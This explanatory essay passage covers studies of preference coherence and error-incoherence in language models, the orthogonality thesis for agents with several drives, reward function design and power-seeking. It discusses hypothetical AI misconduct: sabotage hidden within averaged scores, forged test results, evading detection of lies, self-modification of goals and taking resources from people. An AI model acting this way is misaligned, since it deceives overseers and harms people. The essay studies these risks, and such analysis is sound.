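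A high score isn't always a sign of coherence, because a flat curve also passes the test. A flat curve is reasonable when the choice is between a generator and a paper clip, since even a bad generator is worth more. But a model that ignored the differences between versions would also get a perfect score. Ajayi and colleagues note that the average curves of Opus 4.6 were notably flat, and it had the two lowest shares of curves with a statistically clear upward trend. In GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning reduced that share from 86.1% to 76.8%. Some of the apparent gain from reasoning may therefore come from flatter curves. Scoring only the curves that rise clearly from the worst version to the best would show how much.

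A low score can also mislead. For a version of GLM-4.5 not trained as an assistant, only 10.1% of curves passed, although 87.4% had a clear upward trend. The researchers scored this version using the probabilities it assigned to each answer. These probabilities almost never tie, so even a tiny dip counts as a failure.

Ajayi and colleagues also compared results by subject. When the models answered without reasoning, 68% of their curves about life and species passed, but only about 40% of those about religion or personal freedom did. The researchers suggest that people disagree more about religion and freedom, and that the models reproduce the contradictions in the texts they learned from. This explanation is attractive but has very little evidence so far, because the study included only one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom.

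### Why coherence can seem both high and low

A model can have cycles in less than 1% of random sets of three outcomes and still fail on many ladders. Most sets of three drawn from a varied list of 500 contain outcomes that differ greatly in value, while neighbouring steps on a ladder are much closer. Small errors matter more when the values are close, just as a scale that is off by up to ten grams will always put a cat, a dog and a horse in the right order but will often get two letters the wrong way round.

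Each curve also has six steps, and a dip at any one of them makes the curve fail. If each step had an independent 8% chance of a dip, only 0.92⁶, or about 61%, of curves would pass. The average score of 59.5% is therefore compatible with models that get most individual steps right.

The studies also differ in their evidence about size. *Utility Engineering* compares models ranging from one with half a billion adjustable parameters to GPT-4o. The clearest comparison of sizes by Ajayi and colleagues involves only the three GPT-5.4 models. They point out that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, and suggest that this training might itself make a model more coherent. Their results show that a larger model isn't always more coherent, since Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0%, well above the largest GPT-5.4 model without reasoning. But these results don't contradict the finding that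 very weak models lack even a rough ranking.

The studies suggest that more capable models rank very different outcomes more reliably, but not that they respond reliably to small improvements. The strongest models in these studies include GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6. Developers have since released more capable models, and the same trends may not hold for them, partly because training methods change. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent projects that train models directly to behave consistently. If such training spreads, models could become more coherent by design rather than as a side effect of capability.

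Choices in short, separate conversations also reveal little about whether a model's preferences are stable over time. Jhaveri and colleagues cite evidence that a model's persona, its characteristic way of behaving, drifts during long conversations and tasks. Researchers could test whether its preferences drift too by repeating the same choices at the start and end of a long task.

### The "hot mess" hypothesis

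Preferences over parrots and paintings have no correct answer, so tests of preference coherence check only whether a model's choices are consistent with each other. On tasks with a correct answer, researchers can also test whether the model fails in the same way each time. In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, which holds that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour becomes less consistent and harder to describe as the pursuit of a single goal.

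Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a version of this idea with Sohl-Dickstein as a co-author. They split a model's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

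Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10, and two models each try it four times. The numbers are invented, and the errors are squared distances.

| Model | Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 12, 16, 12, 16 | 14 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Larger | 9, 13, 9, 13 | 11 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |

The larger model's answers are as scattered as the smaller one's, but its error is a quarter as large because the consistent part has almost disappeared. This makes its error-incoherence four times as high. A model can therefore become more "incoherent" in this sense without becoming less predictable.

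Hägele and colleagues generally sampled at least 30 attempts at each task. The tasks included science questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety, and the models included Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula based on probabilities. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from inconsistency.

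Hard questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each science question into a longer half and a shorter half. They split the attempts at each software bug the same way, by number of actions. The longer attempts were much less consistent, though about as accurate, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, the larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers suggest that larger networks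 learn the right objective sooner than they learn to carry out a long series of steps reliably.

These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that reasoning made most models respond more coherently to improvements, because turning reasoning on is different from comparing long attempts with short ones. When Hägele and colleagues allowed models more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A model may benefit from having time to correct itself and still be least consistent when an attempt happens to run long, perhaps because it has gone off course.

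Combining several attempts also helps, since averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to a tenth. This is easy for an exam question but much less practical for an agent that sends emails or deletes files, because it often can't undo an action and try again.

### Do inconsistent errors show inconsistent goals?

Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will often resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements support only part of this prediction, because the consistency of errors is an unreliable guide to goals. A chess player can blunder differently in each game while always wanting to win, and a student who always names Sydney as the capital of Australia is consistently wrong without having a bad goal.

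Averaging over attempts can also hide a goal that appears only occasionally. Suppose an agent does its job properly in nine attempts out of ten and carefully and competently sabotages the work in the tenth. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, its average score is 0.9. Bias² is 0.1² = 0.01, variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total error is 0.1, so error-incoherence is 90%. An agent that fails a tenth of the time through random slips has the same error-incoherence, because for any single pass-or-fail task, error-incoherence measured this way equals 1 minus the failure rate.

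This means that a high score can't rule out a competent and harmful plan within a single attempt, but it doesn't undermine the finding that longer attempts are less consistent.

The choice of tasks also matters. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks involved little reward misspecification, which means rewarding a system for something other than what its developers want. They warn that where it does occur, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds. Arguments about dangerous AI often concern this situation. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported sustained joint action by a large group of AI agents, which is evidence against expecting only scattered failures.

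A more direct test of goals would be to block an agent's way and see what it does. Researchers could restart an agent from shortly before it produced an unintended result and close off the route it had used. An agent that had only made a mistake would have no particular reason to reach the same result again. If it kept finding new routes to that result, that would be good evidence of a goal, even if the agent first produced the result in only one attempt out of ten.

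## Restating the orthogonality thesis for agents with many drives

Blocking an agent's route can reveal that it has a goal, but not whether a more intelligent agent would have a better one. According to the orthogonality thesis, we shouldn't assume that it would. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) writes, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He explains that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with "more or less any final goal".

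Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. A brilliant machine could therefore care only about calculating the digits of pi. It needn't be rational in every sense. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner.

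"More or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

### Possible, easy and likely

Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are possible. He adds in a footnote that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent machine a chosen goal would be easy in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for inferring from the thesis that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI, or even that intelligence and motivation will be almost unrelated. Those claims need separate evidence, because the fact that an agent is possible is little evidence of how likely it is when someone is designing the agents.

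Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes two further versions, neither of which is a prediction about what developers will build. The weak version is that an agent devoted to making paperclips is possible. The strong version adds that such an agent's mind needn't be twisted or inefficient, because pursuing a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

Bostrom thinks building a machine that values only the digits of pi is probably easier than building one that values human welfare. He wrote this before developers began training AI on huge amounts of human writing, and the comparison is less obvious now.

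Bostrom's thesis doesn't require a utility function. He describes agents as having "a set of motivations", and allows that an intelligent system might contain nothing like human beliefs and desires. The phrase "utility function" appears only in an aside about an agent that deletes part of its goals to save storage. He notes that human goals can be inconsistent. *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of the thesis, does treat any goal as equivalent to maximising a utility function. The animal whose food and safety drives each had a veto is a counterexample to that equivalence, but not to his thesis.

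### If an agent has no single goal

*Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) lists "the messy case of human motivations" among four possible weak points in that framework. If several drives take turns controlling an agent, it may have no final goal that could vary independently of its intelligence.

The thesis still holds if we replace the single goal with the agent's whole system of motives. An agent could in principle combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any set of drives and almost any workable rule for settling conflicts between them.

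The original argument for the orthogonality thesis also supports the version for agents with many drives. Bostrom argues that an intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal. The same search can serve several drives in turn. Arbital points out that if someone paid people enough to make paperclips, they could do it competently and would still remember to harvest food. Planning for a result doesn't require valuing it. If we could replace a deer's thirst with a drive to stack stones, its memory for places would be as useful for finding stones as it had been for finding streams.

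The word "workable" excludes some rules, such as the one that left a simulated agent waiting forever between food and water. It also excludes a rule that makes an agent drop its plan whenever another drive becomes slightly stronger, because that agent will never finish a long task. Bostrom anticipates this when he writes that motives may have to be integrated with the way an agent makes decisions, and that integrating them could require intelligence. Intelligence therefore restricts how drives share control more than what they are for. For example, a rule that counts food twice as heavily as safety is as workable as the reverse.

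An agent with several drives can also judge one by the others, as a smoker does when she wishes she didn't crave cigarettes. Müller and Cannon (2021) raised a related objection, arguing that the standard case for AI risk uses "intelligence" to mean sometimes skill at reaching given goals and sometimes a more general ability that might include questioning them. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies that the case still holds under this analysis. Reflection can change an agent's mix of drives, but it has to start from what the agent already cares about. The smoker may decide to quit because she also values her health, but if she valued only nicotine, she would look for cheaper ways to get it.

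This reply assumes that no moral fact motivates everyone who understands it. Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if such facts exist, because an agent might plan very well and still lack the ability to understand them, or might have other desires strong enough to override the motivation those facts provide.

### Drives that intelligence may need

Another objection is that an agent may need some drives to become intelligent. In *Two subsystems*, part of an online series on brain-like AI, Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a steering subsystem into three categories.

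- Category A contains whatever a learner needs to become generally intelligent. Byrnes's candidates are curiosity, a drive to pay attention to things such as human speech and technology, and signals that help set up the learning subsystem.
- Category B contains everything else in a typical human's steering subsystem, including hunger, pain, disgust, awe, and the social instincts behind love, guilt and a sense of justice.
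- Category C contains every other drive a programmer could invent, such as a drive to increase a bank balance, design a better solar cell or do whatever a supervisor wants. Nobody knows how to build the last of these.

Byrnes expects developers to include category A because they have to. He thinks they will add drives from category C because these are obvious ways to reward what the developers want. He expects them to leave out category B because nobody knows how the brain produces those drives.

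Only category A limits the orthogonality thesis, and the limit may be temporary. Byrnes thinks that a system needs innate curiosity when it knows nothing, but that developers could probably switch it off later. By then, a system that wants a better solar cell would have learned that looking for new information helps. Even a permanent curiosity drive could be combined with almost anything from category C.

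Byrnes suspects that curiosity alone would be too undirected, since a machine could spend forever studying the patterns produced by a simple program it runs internally, so he includes a drive to pay attention to people. One critic in a discussion with him doubts that this drive is necessary, because infants hear so much speech that any good general learner would learn to recognise it. The critic thinks that most human learning comes from curiosity and a drive to influence what happens next, and that hunger and thirst are satisfied too quickly to explain most of our learning.

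If the critic is right, category A includes a drive for influence, and every machine that learns as humans do would start with that drive. Byrnes thinks a curious agent could instead learn to seek influence as a means to other ends. Neither has decisive evidence. The critic also expects AI to absorb its values from human culture, which would keep them within the wide range of human goals. Byrnes agrees that this range is very wide, citing a man who tried to set a record for sitting in icy water, but he believes a developer could reward a machine for something no human has ever pursued.

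Byrnes puts concern for others in category B because some people with very unusual social instincts, including high-functioning sociopaths, understand the world well and carry out elaborate plans. He also mentions people with autism or schizophrenia, and a woman without an amygdala who has almost no negative social emotions. These cases suggest that general intelligence doesn't depend on the typical human set of social instincts. They don't show that a mind could do without all of them at once, because each of these people has some. For example, Byrnes says the sociopaths he has known were still more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys.

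### When a better learner ends up with different values

Learning partly determines how an animal's drives compete, so a more capable learner with the same drives might come to value different things. Suppose two systems have the same drive for approval. One learns that careful work earns praise. The other, more capable, discovers that forged test results earn more praise and comes to prefer forging them. Byrnes expects something similar from a machine rewarded for increasing a bank balance. He thinks the machine would work well until it became competent enough to borrow money or break into the bank's website.

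In both examples, values change with intelligence among learners that share the same drives and training, but the orthogonality thesis covers all possible agents. A designer who wanted the cleverer system to value careful work could change its drives or find a better way to detect forgeries. A difference between two learners therefore doesn't show that learning limits which goals are possible. Learning would do so only if there were a goal that no combination of drives and experience could produce at a given level of intelligence.

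Goals are hard to set because designers choose the reward function and the training, and then have to predict what goals a more capable learner will develop from them. For example, training can penalize a lie only if someone notices it, so it may teach the system to avoid getting caught.

Learned values can also override the reward they came from. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though it would feel good. Some people with an addiction take medicine that blocks the drug's effect, which amounts to editing their own reward function. This is usually good for them, but a designer would find it harder to predict what such an agent will eventually do. The restated thesis should therefore refer to the motives an agent ends up with, which may be very different from its initial drives.

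### An AI that rewrites its own goals

An agent normally has a reason to protect its goals, because a future self that wants something else will not pursue them. James Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, describe when it might change them anyway. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence.)

Suppose an AI that wants only paperclips can make 100 with Alice's help and 50 alone. It offers to pay her the equivalent of 20 paperclips afterwards. Alice refuses, because she knows that once she has helped, the AI will gain nothing by paying. If the AI can make itself care about keeping promises and prove to her that it has, she will help. The AI ends up with 80 paperclips instead of 50, so the change serves its original goal.

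An AI has reason to change its utility function to win others' trust only if it cares how they treat it and they can see at least part of that function. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it has no need for their trust. A more intelligent AI is more likely to notice when such a change would help it, so its intelligence affects its goals. Miller and colleagues conclude that this violates a strong version of the thesis, on which almost any pairing of intelligence and goal could exist in any environment, but not their weak version, which requires only that some environment allows each pairing.

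They also imagine an extreme case in which many equally advanced AIs compete for barely enough resources to survive. Each could gain a slight advantage by giving more weight to being a good ally or a dangerous enemy, so the survivors might end up with nearly the same utility function. This result depends on strong assumptions, including that the AIs can't agree to limit the competition.

These changes can give an agent with one goal several others, but they don't reliably make it kind. In the paper's preprint, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser agree to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its values, and they accept because the extra thumbtacks make the deal worthwhile by their new shared standard. The paperclip maximiser has now agreed to two changes, each of which looked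 like an improvement at the time, and ends up hating paperclips. It could have prevented this by making the first change on condition that it would never accept another that was worse by its original goal. Miller and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't weaken the case for taking the risks of AI seriously.

### Are many drives safer than one?

How extreme an agent is depends more on how its drives respond to growing resources than on how many drives it has. People sometimes hope that an agent with many drives would be less extreme than a paperclip maximiser, because hunger stops after a meal and diminishing returns can make an agent divide its time between several rewards.

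Suppose an agent has a comfort drive that earns it 5 points for each unit of resources it spends, up to 10 units. It also has a collecting drive that earns 1 point for every unit, without limit. The agent maximises its total points.

| Resources available | Spent on comfort | Spent on collecting | Share spent on collecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 99% |

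Comfort has five times the weight of collecting, but only until the agent is comfortable, at 10 units. Someone who tested the agent with 8 units would see no sign of the collecting drive, because the agent would spend them all on comfort. If collecting also stopped earning points at 10 units, the agent would have no direct use for more than 20.

Even a machine with a limited goal might keep acquiring resources to make sure that it had succeeded. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips, and which could use more resources to check its count after making them. Suppose success is worth 100 points, the chance of a mistake is 1%, and each check halves that chance. The first check raises the expected score by 0.5 points, the second by 0.25, and the seventh by about 0.008. If each check also subtracts 0.01 points, the machine stops after six. If checks subtract nothing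 and no other action would raise the score more, it never stops.

This gives some support to the hope for many drives, because a second drive can give a machine a reason to stop checking. It could be a drive to save electricity or to do something else. But if the drive to do something else is insatiable, the machine will move its resources there.

A drive that protects other people can restrain an insatiable one only if it is strong enough. Suppose the collecting agent has 100 units of its own and can get more only by taking them from people. For each unit taken, its collecting drive adds 1 point to its score and its sympathy drive subtracts some. If the sympathy drive subtracts 2 points per unit, the agent takes nothing, but if it subtracts only half a point, the agent takes everything it can.

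The sympathy drive's penalty also has to keep growing with the harm. Suppose the agent gains 1 point for each unit it takes and loses 2, up to a total loss of 50. It will refuse to take 20 units, because it would gain 20 points and lose 40. But it will take 900, because it would gain 900 and lose only 50. Capping a protective drive can therefore make an agent more dangerous, even though capping a greedy drive makes it safer. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes two similar dangers. An agent may care far too little about people losing control of their future, or it may value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs that loss.

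Human social instincts are the best evidence that some sets of drives produce real concern for others. Byrnes imagines a powerful being offering him a reward for hurting distant aliens he will never meet. He would refuse, because the thought of their suffering would itself be unpleasant. A machine whose reward depended only on visible consequences would have no such reason to refuse. But human instincts produce compassion only some of the time, and few people have had enough power to show how someone with these instincts would act without outside restraint.

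Byrnes has also sketched a machine with two motives. It scores each plan on how many paperclips it will produce and on how well it fits the idea that humans remain in control, then combines the scores to choose a plan. The second score covers what happens during the plan as well as how it ends, so the machine couldn't score well by taking power now and giving it back later. If the machine averages the scores, a large enough number of paperclips could still outweigh human control. Giving each drive a veto would prevent that, but the vetoes might not last if weakening them could benefit both drives, as in the example of the hollow, the thicket and the clearing.

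An agent that combines two easily satisfied drives into one utility function can still be easy to satisfy, so unifying drives isn't dangerous in itself. The danger is that an agent may trade away a protective drive, or that people may judge it safe based on a balance of motives that later changes.

### The case for reward function design

Since the content of the drives matters so much, someone has to work out which ones to give a machine. In 2025 Byrnes called for a research field to do this, named reward function design. He points out that a small change to the reward can completely change what a system learns. A program rewarded for winning at the board game Othello learns to win, and the same program with the sign of the reward reversed learns to lose just as skilfully. Yet a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards, may devote a few paragraphs to choosing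 the reward and the rest to maximising it. Byrnes sees the same imbalance among neuroscientists who work on AI, who mostly study the learning subsystem and neglect the innate drives.

Byrnes's main proposal is that a reward can depend on what a system thinks. Most AI rewards depend on what a system does and on the visible results, but a person can feel bad just from believing that a faraway friend is suffering. Byrnes thinks the brain's reward function responds to the learned content of thoughts, and that a similar reward might give a machine a reason not to deceive people even when it won't get caught. He has no finished design and offers this as a direction for research.

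One reader suggested using simulated societies to search for good reward functions. Byrnes replied that a search helps only if some of the options are safe, and compared the current options to a "100-dimensional snake pit". He agrees that researchers will need trial and error to decide how strong each drive should be. But a test may differ from the real world in a way that matters. For instance, an AI might learn to feel compassion for other AIs but not for humans.

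Another reader pointed to existing proposals for goals that would let people switch an AI off. Byrnes answered that these describe what an AI should want, while a reward function has to be working code. The proposals tend to leave out how a program that learned about the world from scratch would recognise a person or an off switch. He added that if somebody could write the right motivation as exact code, they could give it directly to the part of the system that makes plans and would not need reward learning.

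Byrnes acknowledges that this distinction is also a problem for his own programme, because a good reward function won't guarantee good motives. A system that learns its reward function too closely will exploit any errors in it, but if designers stop the learning early, its motives will depend on accidents of its training.

The programme also matters less if future systems get their abilities mainly by imitating human writing, as Thorstad's discussion suggests they might. He argues that we can't assume someone would have to write an advanced system's goals as a crude formula. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood the problem, but weaker evidence about what it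 would do, since sociopaths can also answer questions about ethics correctly. Byrnes thinks his own worries also apply to language models if most of their competence comes from reinforcement learning.

### Do agents with many drives seek power?

Bostrom combined the orthogonality thesis with instrumental convergence, the claim that resources and survival are useful for almost any goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The two claims are independent, so even if the orthogonality thesis is true, agents with strange goals may or may not seek power.

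Thorstad separates instrumental convergence into three claims. The weakest is that some things, such as money, would help achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger one is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. The strongest is that these agents would pursue them so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. He argues that the leading arguments don't establish the strongest claim. He gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

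Having many drives does little to weaken the first claim, because the claim applies to each drive separately. More resources may serve drives that conflict on almost everything else. The animal with two vetoes would accept anything that gave it more of both food and safety, and money can buy both a meal and a lock for the door. The second claim is more vulnerable because a single opposing drive, if strong enough, can stop the agent, as Thorstad's sense of fairness does, though an AI won't necessarily have such a drive.

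Inconsistency could also prevent an agent from carrying out a long plan. If it has a 6% chance of switching drives at each step, as the hungry and thirsty mice did at each choice, it has only about a 4.5% chance of getting through 50 steps without a switch. This protects people only if the agent abandons the plan when it switches drives. If money helps satisfy every drive, the agent can change its mind about what to spend it on and keep collecting it. The protection is much weaker against short plans, since the same agent would get through five steps without a switch about 73% of the time.
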